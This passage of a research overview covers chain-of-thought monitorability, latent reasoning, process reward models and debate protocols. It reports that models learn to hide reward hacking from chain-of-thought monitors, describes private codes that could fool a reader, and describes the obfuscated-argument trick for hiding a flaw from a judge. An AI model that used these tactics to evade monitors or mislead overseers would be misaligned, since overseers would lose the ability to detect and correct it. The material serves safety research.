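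A plausible reason for the correlation is that people usually leave their working out of what they write, so a model that predicts their text well has to do some of that working itself. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 to predict the year of a journal volume, although the citation doesn't show the addition. A model that can do the addition in one forward pass gives the right year a higher probability, which lowers its perplexity. The same ability would help a model predict answer keys, financial tables and proofs that skip the easy lines.

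A correlation across models can't prove this, however, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be bigger, and bigger models usually have more layers and remember more. Draganover's claim that better perplexity "reliably increases" unwritten reasoning is a safe prediction about the next model, but it doesn't establish the cause. The prediction alone creates a practical problem, because developers try to improve perplexity in pretraining. According to the compilation, halting the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably mean halting that improvement. Even that might not be enough, because changes to the architecture can separately increase unwritten reasoning. Pachocki likewise lists better pretraining among the reasons OpenAI can rely less and less on reading what its models write.

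### Extra tokens that state nothing

Even tokens with no content can help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on a puzzle. In simplified form, the task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten. With longer lists, the models did much better when they produced a row of dots before answering. These filler tokens give a model more forward passes but contain no written steps.

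A list of twelve numbers contains 220 groups of three. Each group can be checked independently, so a model can divide the checking among the dots and collect the results at the end. The dots add parallel work without lengthening the longest chain of dependent steps, because each dot is the same whatever the model computed while producing it. Writing a number such as 541 lengthens the chain, since the next forward pass can start from that number.

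The models learned to use the filler dots only when their training also included written solutions with comparisons that could run in parallel. Solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't teach them to. This suggested that ordinary language models, which learn from working written by people, might not use filler tokens at all. When Lanham and others at Anthropic tried dots on an earlier model, its accuracy didn't rise.

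More recent models do benefit from extra text that adds no information. When Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition problems immediately, it got 45% right. Putting a string of meaningless counting before the answer raised this to 51%, and repeating the question several times helped about as much. The gain is modest, but it means an overseer can no longer assume that text with no visible content doesn't help a model solve a problem.

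### Running the same layers again

Looping, unlike filler tokens, adds serial steps. A model that runs k layers L times sends each token through k × L layers but stores weights for only k. In Google's 2025 paper *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, cited in 新智元's article *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a looped model performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks.

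Jonas Geiping and others (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that could repeat its middle layers as many times as the user chose. Its scores on reasoning tests rose as it repeated them more, until it was using about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights.

Looping should also help with questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" because facts stored only in the lower layers become available again on the next loop.

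How much more reasoning a deeper model can do without writing steps down depends on the task. If each step depends on the previous one and there is no shortcut, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps that fit. Tasks whose steps can be merged in pairs, such as tracking a ball under swapped cups, gain far more. Going from ten rounds of merging to twenty raises the number of swaps the model can track from about a thousand to over a million, if the network is wide enough.

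In the usual design, a small, fixed number of loops lets the model do more steps without writing them down, but a long enough chain of steps still has to pass through the text. This is because the first loop on a new token can't use what the last loop computed for the previous token unless the model wrote it down. This changes if the model can loop any number of times, or if it passes an unreadable state from one token to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites Geiping's design among those that could let models stop putting their thoughts into words.

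### What is known about Astra

The Information reported that Astra loops its layers, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping, which implies that it used some, but the number of loops and the layers they cover were not public when Greenblatt commented on the report in September. Draganover still wrote "reportedly" in December. Pachocki's comparison puts depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits the possible change but doesn't give an absolute figure, because OpenAI never published how many layers GPT-4 has.

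Looping may not explain Astra's 30 or 40 minutes. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping caused Astra's shorter chains of thought. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer written steps. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but people don't generally take this as a sign that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

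That explains short chains of thought well, but not what Astra can do with no chain at all. The compilation has more direct evidence on this. OpenAI's line relating perplexity to unwritten reasoning passes close to Astra, partly because OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the line. Barlark reports that when draganover refitted the line to the earlier models alone, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above it on another. If this is right, better prediction can't account for the whole jump. *Astra is hard to monitor* reaches a similar conclusion from the timeline and calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

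The unexplained part could come from looping, from test problems that leaked into the training data, or from some other change in training. A trend line fitted to only a few models can also make the next one look more exceptional than it is. Isolating the effect of looping would require training two models that differ only in looping and testing both on new problems.

Pachocki's statement makes it unlikely that depth is the main cause of the longer trend. Extrapolating a nine-month doubling time back to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. An increase from 20 seconds to 30 minutes is roughly a hundredfold, while depth at most doubled. Most of the growth must have come from models that recognise more or make better use of about the same number of steps.

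### Which tasks now fit

The time a person spends on a task is a poor measure of how many steps must be done in sequence. A student may spend most of 40 minutes on approaches that fail. A model that identifies the right approach immediately may need only a short calculation, which its layers can do without written steps.

Other tasks are quick for people but hard for models. Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Someone with a phone could answer in a minute or two. When Gemini 3 Pro answered immediately, it got 60% of questions with two linked facts right and 34% of those with three. No model he tested did much better than guessing on questions with four. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so Astra may do better. But accuracy fell steeply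 with each added fact, as one would expect if the number of dependent steps matters more than the time a person needs.

Models can now solve competition problems with a recognisable method within forward passes, at least some of the time. They can also work through short chains of facts and make a judgement like the diagnosis of preeclampsia this way. They still need text for long exact calculations with no shortcut, and for work in which the next step depends on something they can't know in advance, such as the error message from a program they have just run. For this kind of work, the actions and their results provide part of the record, whether or not the model writes any reasoning.

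Reliability also limits what models can do without writing steps down. Suppose AISI's 40 minutes is a 50% horizon like Greenblatt's and the curve has b = 1. The model would then succeed 90% of the time only on problems of about four and a half minutes or less. If a plan had ten unwritten steps of that length and all had to be right, it would succeed 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. A model that can check its written work has much better odds, so writing steps down can help even when the model could do without it.

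Even on a task that needs writing, a model may leave out the part that matters to an overseer, like the patient's age in Bürger and colleagues' example. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the chain of thought to the notebook of a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read it but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. A model wouldn't need to store the conclusion it leaves out, since it could work it out again from the same prompt in each forward pass. The horizon should therefore be compared with the length of the longest piece of reasoning that would give the plan away if written, not with the length of the whole task.

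*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) stated that language models could do sophisticated, multi-step reasoning only with a chain of thought. Unless contamination explains most of Astra's result, that is no longer true of competition mathematics. The paper also warned that fewer tasks would require models to write out their reasoning as they learned to do more of it internally. Apart from any change in ability, it noted, models may leave out important steps if developers penalise long chains of thought to save money.

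Developers could slow the trend by limiting depth, and an outside auditor could verify that limit more easily than most safety promises. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, companies are unlikely to keep depth low by choice if greater depth makes better products. A limit on depth also wouldn't stop the gains from pretraining.

In every design with a fixed depth, a long enough chain of dependent steps must still pass through the text, so the bottleneck view holds on that narrow claim. The 2026 measurements favour the sceptics on how much a model can do below that limit. Models could always leave a bias, a decision to give a wrong answer or a simple trick unwritten, and they can now solve, without writing steps down, some problems that take a good student half an hour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats reading a model's reasoning as a core part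 of oversight. The evidence supports that for long plans, but by a smaller margin than a year ago.

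## What rewarding each step changes

Proponents of the step-checking view expect that rewarding a model for each good step will teach it to work through those steps. On the bottleneck view, the model may learn only to write the steps down, which would make its written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

### How a process reward model works

People can't grade every solution that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict the grade each step deserves. Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59 and writes:

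1. 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5.
2. 3 + 5 = 8.
3. The answer is 85.

Someone first has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit for this kind of training, marks the end of each step with a string of line breaks.

Each step then needs a label. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that puts the right answer out of reach unless the model revises it. Steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect. In this sum, most annotators would probably mark line 3 as the first error, but the mistake is arguably in line 2, where the carry should have been included.

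The reward model learns to predict these labels from the question and the steps so far. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training as raising the probability that the reward model gives to the true position of the first error. If the model gives the three lines probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, then it gives line 3 a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of being the first error, and training raises that figure.

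To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) gives the sum and the mean as the typical choices, and some developers multiply the scores instead. The choice can change which solution ranks higher. A solution with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2 has a mean of 0.70 and a product of 0.18, while one with three scores of 0.65 has a mean of 0.65 and a product of 0.27. The solution with one bad step therefore ranks higher by the mean but lower by the product. Summing positive scores also favours longer solutions.

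Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, to decide which unfinished ones to continue, or to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Only the last use changes the model that writes the solutions.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school word problems. Feedback on final answers alone gave about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps and needed fewer labels, but getting a low rate of faulty reasoning required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Compared with the best earlier system, the researchers reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. They recommend outcome feedback where people can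 check results reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere, including in education, where the steps themselves matter.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI made a larger comparison using competition mathematics. Their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and compared three ways of choosing one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, a reward model trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew.

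The announcement also says process supervision has a safety benefit because it trains a model to produce reasoning people endorse. In this comparison, though, the reward models only ranked solutions that another model had already written. The result is good evidence that step labels help a reward model recognise a sound solution, but it can't show how rewarding steps would change the model that writes the solutions.

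### Where human steps enter

Splitting a solution at line breaks works reasonably well for mathematics, where a new line often marks some progress. Programs are harder to split because their parts are nested. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a reward model may mark down valid code because it was split at an awkward place. The survey finds no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends.

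Some developers make the model fit the grader by fine-tuning it to write "Step 1:" and "Step 2:", as *PDCR* (2026) describes. The paper also describes methods that place the boundaries between steps according to the model's confidence in the next token. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) mentions cuts at tokens with high entropy, where the model could plausibly have continued in many ways. In 36 + 59, a model might be undecided at the start between adding the units and rounding 59 to 60, and then nearly certain of every token in "6 + 9 = 15". The cut would fall where the model chose its method, which is a better place than the end of a line.

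Even so, these divisions all fall between tokens. Claude's two paths to 95, one for the rough size and one for the last digit, run inside a single forward pass. No boundary in the text can separate them, so a process reward model can't reward one without the other.

"Correct" is also hard to define. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the earlier literature never defined it formally, and proposes a definition under which a solution reaches the right answer exactly when all its steps are correct. Modern reasoning models routinely produce solutions that don't fit this definition, because they make mistakes and then fix them. If a model writes 85, notices the missing carry and changes its answer to 95, the first-error rule marks the correction as incorrect. A model trained on such labels could learn to leave its mistakes and corrections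 out of the text, where a monitor would want to see them.

### Credit for progress

Human labels are also expensive, especially in subjects that need experts, as *MM-PRM* (2025) notes. A common substitute came from a system called Math-Shepherd. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), it estimates whether a step is correct by having a model continue from that step and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. This method requires a known answer but doesn't need a person to read each step.

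*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, which is how often continuations from that step reach the right answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 16" but corrects the error and reaches the right answer in six of eight continuations, the false step gets a value of 0.75. A true but useless step, such as "36 is an even number", gets a value equal to the model's chance of success without it.

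*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each step by how much it changes the chance of a right answer. This is nearly the same quantity as the advantage that Du and colleagues later measured for each line of a chain of thought. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 70% gets 0.3, and the remark about even numbers gets nothing. Setlur and colleagues take the probabilities from a separate model, called the prover. A prover that always failed or always succeeded would be useless, because every difference would be close to zero. When the researchers used these rewards to guide a search for solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with a reward model for final answers, and the search used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

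This removes the reader's opinion of the step from the reward, so "36 + 60 = 96, less 1" would earn as much credit as a carry that helped the prover just as much. A person would also no longer need to be able to follow the step, so a line of gibberish would earn full credit if it helped the prover.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful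 for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models usually generalise poorly to mathematics harder than the standard school and competition sets. They also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks in the grader without reasoning any better. OpenAI says that it, too, rewards only outcomes.

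Researchers have since also used step rewards to train agents, which act through other programs. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a step for a data-analysis agent consists of a thought, an action and its result. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) divides an agent's work into the stages of a workflow and rewards each stage that establishes what it was supposed to. For example, if a stage should leave a table with no missing values, a program can count any that remain. The researchers check stages with the proof checker Lean or Python code where they can. Elsewhere they use a language model, which must support its verdict with observed evidence.

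Here the steps come openly from a person's plan, and the grader checks results more than sentences. This mostly fits the step-checking view. It also avoids much of DeepSeek's second problem, but only for stages whose results a program can check.

### Penalising what the text admits

Developers can also reward or penalize a model for what its chain of thought reveals. They usually do this to discourage reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding agent might change the tests so that any program passes.

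*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that one of OpenAI's models often wrote down such plans before carrying them out. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks, while one that could read only its actions and outputs caught 60%. The researchers then trained another model with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. At first this helped, and the model became more capable without hacking more. With further training, it kept hacking but stopped mentioning the hacks in its reasoning.

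Baker and colleagues explain that reading the text works because a model that has just written "let me try to skip some of the unit tests" is more likely to skip them. This may also be why the penalty helps for a while, since discouraging the sentence blocks one route to the hack. But the hack still earns reward, so training will reinforce any harmless-looking text that leads to it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to the report as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the text. In a comparable run without visibility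 of the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

If signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the text fell only from 89 to 80. So the pressure can't have discouraged much hacking, though this is one small run with one comparison.

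Neither experiment directly tests process supervision, because both trained against suspicious text instead of rewarding correct steps. But a process reward model also grades text that the model being trained controls. If that model can reach the answer without the written steps, it can write whatever steps score well and answer as before. Better steps should lead to better answers when the model needs the text, as with a long calculation.

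### Rewarding text that predicts the output

A chain of thought can become less informative even when training doesn't reward or penalize it directly. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks with a deliberate loophole. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a maths problem. In another, the model had to translate a theorem into Lean, and a trivial statement that compiled earned full reward. On both tasks, models trained only on this reward learned to write plausible reasoning and then use the loophole, and a monitor's accuracy fell sharply.

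Language models then graded the reasoning from 0 to 4. On the Lean task, it scored 4.0 for legibility but 0.98 for coverage, which is how completely it accounts for the output. The reasoning was easy to follow but left out most of what mattered. However, the researchers had made hacking easy to discover, and in the maths task they did this by putting a hint about the loophole in the prompt.

Their remedy is to reward reasoning that is informative about the output. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output, and each pair then earns

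reward = log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output, given each reasoning in the group))

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so before the division the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. Nobody has to say what a step is or which behaviour to look for, and no monitor takes part that the model could learn to fool.

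With this reward added, coverage on the Lean task rose to 2.47, and hacking fell but didn't disappear. The obvious way to cheat is to put the answer in the reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, that its grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. This gained the model little, because a copy adds no reward when the other chains lead to the same answer.

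A model could also use a private code. For example, it might open with "Okay" before honest work and "Let's see" before a hack, which would be informative to the model but not to a reader. To discourage this, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given text. The penalty keeps the meaning of the text roughly fixed, so the model has to earn the reward mainly by writing different reasoning.

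They tried this on a coding model that they had trained to hide its hacks. The rate of hacking fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of genuinely correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the hacks before the change and 37.4% of the remaining hacks afterward, while its false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they instead rewarded the model just for reasoning at about the same length, the monitor caught 3.9% of the hacks.

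To find out what had changed, the researchers paired each model's reasoning with the other's code-writing. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning, which the old model could already turn into correct code, and changing which model wrote the code made little difference. In this case, the reward changed the behaviour by changing the text it depended on. This is the best evidence here for the step-checking view, although the monitor still missed more than half of the remaining hacks.

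In their summary of the study, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add that the training makes reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning they hadn't first damaged. They used Du and colleagues' test for passages that change the probability of the model's answer. The table gives the results for a threshold of ten percentage points. "Shortened" refers to a model the researchers had first trained to write less.

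| Task | Texts with at least one such passage | Share of passages that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 41.9% → 45.5% | 29.0% → 27.7% |
| Science questions, shortened | 37.4% → 41.9% | 26.4% → 30.7% |
| Moral judgements | 15.0% → 18.0% | 7.3% → 4.3% |
| Moral judgements with a misleading cue | 24.0% → 32.0% | 8.6% → 5.9% |

The first column rises in every row, but the 95% intervals before and after training always overlap. The texts also became longer, about twice as long for moral judgements, which gives each one more chances to contain a passage that matters. The share of passages that matter rose only in the shortened model. The claim about relevance is therefore weaker than the coding result.

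*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, one of which does use a monitor's verdict as a reward. All three generally raised monitorability scores, but the paper's two scoring methods sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

### Supervising the computation itself

All these methods act on what the model writes or does. Researchers can also train a model's intermediate values directly if they know which ones it uses. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama 3.1 8B answers this question by adding 6 and 4 and turning the sum into a month. Across 1,074 questions with sums up to 96, the original model got 36.3% right.

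They trained the model in two ways on questions with sums up to 24. Ordinary fine-tuning rewarded the correct month and raised accuracy on the full set to 71.9%. The other method adjusted the number circles for the starting month and the number to add at layer 18, where Llama does the addition. It moved the model's average position for each number towards its exact place on the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, without using the model's answers. This raised accuracy to 73.3%.

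Both methods made the circles for the sum sharper. After fine-tuning, the fit to a perfect circle, on a scale where 1 is exact, improved by an average of 0.23 for periods related to counting in tens and by about 0.04 for other periods. So training on correct months improved the method Llama already used, and doesn't seem to have taught it to count round the calendar. Rewarding good answers, or steps that look good, may not teach a model the human method.

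Training on the circles evidently also changed something else that mattered more for accuracy. When Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain from training when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most.

In a second task, Llama had to break lines of text at a fixed width. To do this, it keeps a count of characters on a helix. The original model's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning on the line breaks reduced this error to 4.6 characters, and supervising the helix reduced it to 7.3. But supervising the helix made it much tidier, with a fit of 0.93, compared with 0.73 after fine-tuning on the line breaks. A model's internals can therefore look more like the textbook account while the model does the task less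 well, which is a reason for caution about rewarding internals that look right.

Todd and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bai and others, who enabled transformers to learn multi-digit multiplication by training the models' internal states to contain intermediate sums. This method comes closer to rewarding the steps of a computation than any process reward model does. But researchers have to know the right values and where to put them, and so far they know this only for a few simple tasks.

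The evidence suggests that rewarding steps changes only the text when a grader scores the text but the model can earn its reward without relying on it, which fits the bottleneck view. When the output depends on the text, as in the coding experiment, changing the text changes what the model does, which fits the step-checking view. None of these studies compared a model's internal steps before and after training with a process reward model, so they can't show that rewarding human steps makes a model use those steps in its computation.

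## Splitting tasks so that a weaker overseer can check them

People who favor checking steps think an overseer can judge a small enough step without knowing how the model found it. People who favor examining the model's internals doubt that this is enough when the danger is a hidden motive. The disagreement matters most for questions that are too hard for the overseer to judge whole. Factored cognition is the idea that people can split such a question into smaller and smaller parts until someone with little time or expertise can judge each one. The overseers choose the split, so it need not resemble anything inside the model.

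### Amplification

Paul Christiano's best-known proposal of this kind is iterated amplification, which he set out with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Someone planning a holiday could give assistants small tasks, such as looking up flight prices or the weather in May. Amplification replaces the assistants with models. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes describes the training on the podcast AXRP (2021). One model learns to imitate a person doing the small tasks. The person then plans the whole holiday with that model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together.

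Each repetition adds a level to the tree of questions. If every question splits in two, ten levels produce 1,024 small tasks. The final model imitates the whole tree without anyone having to run it. Proponents hope the model will keep the judgement of the people it imitates, because everyone in the tree understands what they are doing. Training only requires the model to give the answer that the tree would give, not to go through the tree internally.

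Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on algorithmic problems, such as finding where an item ends up when the same shuffle is repeated many times. The teacher only needed to know how to reduce each question to easier ones. For example, to find an item's position after eight shuffles, the teacher could ask for its position after four, then ask where four more would move it from there.

Splitting also helped an early language model, GPT-3, with nested arithmetic. The research group EleutherAI reported that splitting raised accuracy from 4.4% to 39.5% on expressions with two levels of nesting, and from 1.6% to 17.2% on those with three. Accuracy still fell with each added level, as expected when one wrong part can make the whole answer wrong.

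### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only part of an argument can jointly judge it, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, even if it was false, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

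Judges who saw no argument judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than guessing. When judges assessed the subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, and rejected 24 false claims and 14 true ones. So it was nearly always right when it accepted a claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones.

These figures are favorable to the method because Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on those choices. Under another rule, which Ought used to study the errors, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

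In eight of those nine mistakes, the judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased to see it spread, but the reviewer was pleased because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The critic could only answer with quotations, which could not show that something was missing. In other cases the evidence against a claim was scattered over a review of about 5,000 characters, and a 200-character extract could not convey it.

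Ought called the experiment exploratory and expected larger trees and more kinds of evidence to help. The experiment does show where a small step can go wrong. Several parts may be true without being enough to establish the whole, so someone also has to judge whether they are enough.

### Offices, relays and infinite bureaucracies

Ought also explored splitting a task over time. In the relay programming experiment listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, people took turns at programming puzzles, each working for about ten minutes before passing on their notes. One player compared the experience to returning to an old project of their own. If the notes didn't explain what to try next, the player spent much of their turn working that out.

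John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that hard problems rarely split well. He compared amplification's tree of helpers to an infinite bureaucracy, and pointed out that real bureaucracies get poor results even though most people in them are honestly trying to help. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But a safety strategy based on splitting has to work for nearly every problem that comes up, and one part that can't be divided may ruin the rest.

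Engineering teams illustrate the difficulty of splitting tasks. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software that uses it, or to discover that the customer never needed the laser to be so precise. A specialist who is asked only about the laser won't find either solution. Team members therefore spend much of their time explaining things to one another, until their knowledge overlaps heavily.

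Wentworth also expects large trees to spread bad ideas. If a helper far down the tree produces a false but persuasive message, the helpers above may keep passing it up because it is persuasive.

His critics replied that copies of one model, unlike office workers, have no rival careers, and that developers can perfect a way of working together once and give it to every copy. Wentworth agreed that the shared procedure was a real advantage and wanted people to test it. He was less convinced by the argument that the tree could be far larger than any human organisation, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

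Experience with human organisations is a reason for caution, but it can't settle how well copies of a model would do. It also comes mainly from splitting work that nobody has done yet. Checking a finished answer may be easier to split, because the model that found the answer can propose the parts.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate splits up the work of checking an answer. Two models argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement until a human judge can settle it. For instance, a dispute about a large program might end up depending only on which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

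Barnes and Christiano tried this with people debating physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem and described it in *Debate update* (2020).

The simplest example is the number RSA-2048, which is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it has factors, but finding them is much harder. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and offers two subclaims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

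The trick works in general. Someone defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because "if A, then F" is false when A is true and, by the rules of logic, true when A is false. Nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether A is true. Splitting each assertion the same way gives four, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024, still with just one false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random will find the false one about 2% of the time.

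Honest arguments can be long as well. Suppose an honest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a cautious judge should reject it. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point before they could side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

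Suppose a dishonest argument also has 100 steps, with one flaw in an unknown place. Each step is again 99% likely to be sound, but they can't all be sound. A judge who examines one step of either argument will probably see nothing wrong. The arguments differ in how their errors are related, which the judge can't learn from a single step.

Mismatch contributes to this problem even when a model is honest. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because of concepts and instincts formed over thousands of problems, yet be unable to write a convincing argument that a layperson can check line by line. Similarly, a model may reach the right answer by its own method, yet be unable to identify which line of an unfamiliar argument is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even if a model's own computation is short, a version that people can judge may be too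 long for the model to write down.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They doubted that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's later probabilities are inconsistent with the earlier ones in the predicted direction. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Rewards grow from round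 to round, so an honest prover that exposes an inconsistency late can still make up for earlier losses.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but it can still give the whole claim a probability of zero because it knows one part is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the next estimate is off by about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

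The estimator could also give low probabilities to an honest argument. For the honest prover to win anyway, two conditions must hold. It must be able to answer every subquestion correctly on nearly all inputs, and its argument must be stable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define roughly as

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong value, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the errors fall on a random quarter of them, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In the argument with one flaw somewhere in 100 steps, a 1% chance of error at each step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

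After d rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three rounds, this is 1/256 for the drug question, where ρ is 4. If ρ is 100, it is 1/100,000,000, which is probably too small for training to detect.

An unstable argument may therefore lose even if it is true, but a false one shouldn't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it describes how training should push the models but doesn't show that any particular answer is correct. It also depends on the person in the last round judging correctly and on training finding the strategies described in the theory.

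The estimator needs more computation than the prover. The proved bound contains a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the result is useful mainly when each split produces few subclaims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

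### Debate in practice

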